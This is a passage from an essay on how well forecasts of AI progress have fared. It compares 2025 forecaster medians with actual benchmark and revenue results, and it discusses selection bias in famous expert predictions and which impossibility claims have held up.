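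The best test of the theory comes from a survey at the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast both AI's abilities and its effects for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
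| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts of ability were fairly accurate, but the two about effects were not. Revenue was nearly twice what was forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what was forecast. The forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The accuracy of predictions about AI's abilities has varied with who made them. Simon and Minsky expected too much, most experts in 2022 expected too little, and the AI enthusiasts of 2025 were roughly right.

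The other half of the theory is harder to judge. Revenue measures what customers will pay, and companies may buy a tool long before it changes how they treat patients or how many people they employ. On jobs and medicine, the evidence comes mostly from famous remarks like Hinton's, and nobody scored those remarks alongside the less quotable forecasts people made at the same time.

### The forecasts nobody retells

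People retell Rutherford's remark because he was wrong. Suppose experts call a hundred inventions impossible and are right about 95. Few people write about the 95 that never appeared, so someone who learns only the famous stories will think experts are nearly always wrong about what is impossible.

Stories about overconfidence are selective too. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI within 40 years. They were right, but their forecasts are much less famous than Minsky's. Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as a single prediction in their database.

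A complete record avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But its writers choose what to predict and grade the results themselves. They could have scored much higher with safer predictions, so the 48% success rate is weak evidence of how well they understand AI.

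### When "impossible" has held up

Some claims of impossibility have held up well. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or methods for squaring the circle, which means using only a ruler and compasses to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Nobody has succeeded at either since. In 1882 the mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this construction is impossible, and a perpetual motion machine would break laws of energy that physicists have tested in many experiments.

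The Academy's two claims cover every possible method, and so does Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Rutherford's evidence was only about firing protons at atoms, and the doubts about Go were only about checking moves one by one. Both were sound about those methods, but other methods worked. The belief that people are already close to the limit of persuasion is more like the doubts about Go, because it rests on what people and machines have managed so far.

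A long run of failed forecasts is also poor evidence that something is impossible. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted arrived 30 years late. An ordinary phone can now hold a conversation and translate a document, much as Japan's trade ministry had hoped in 1982, although it uses neural networks rather than the logical inference the ministry funded.
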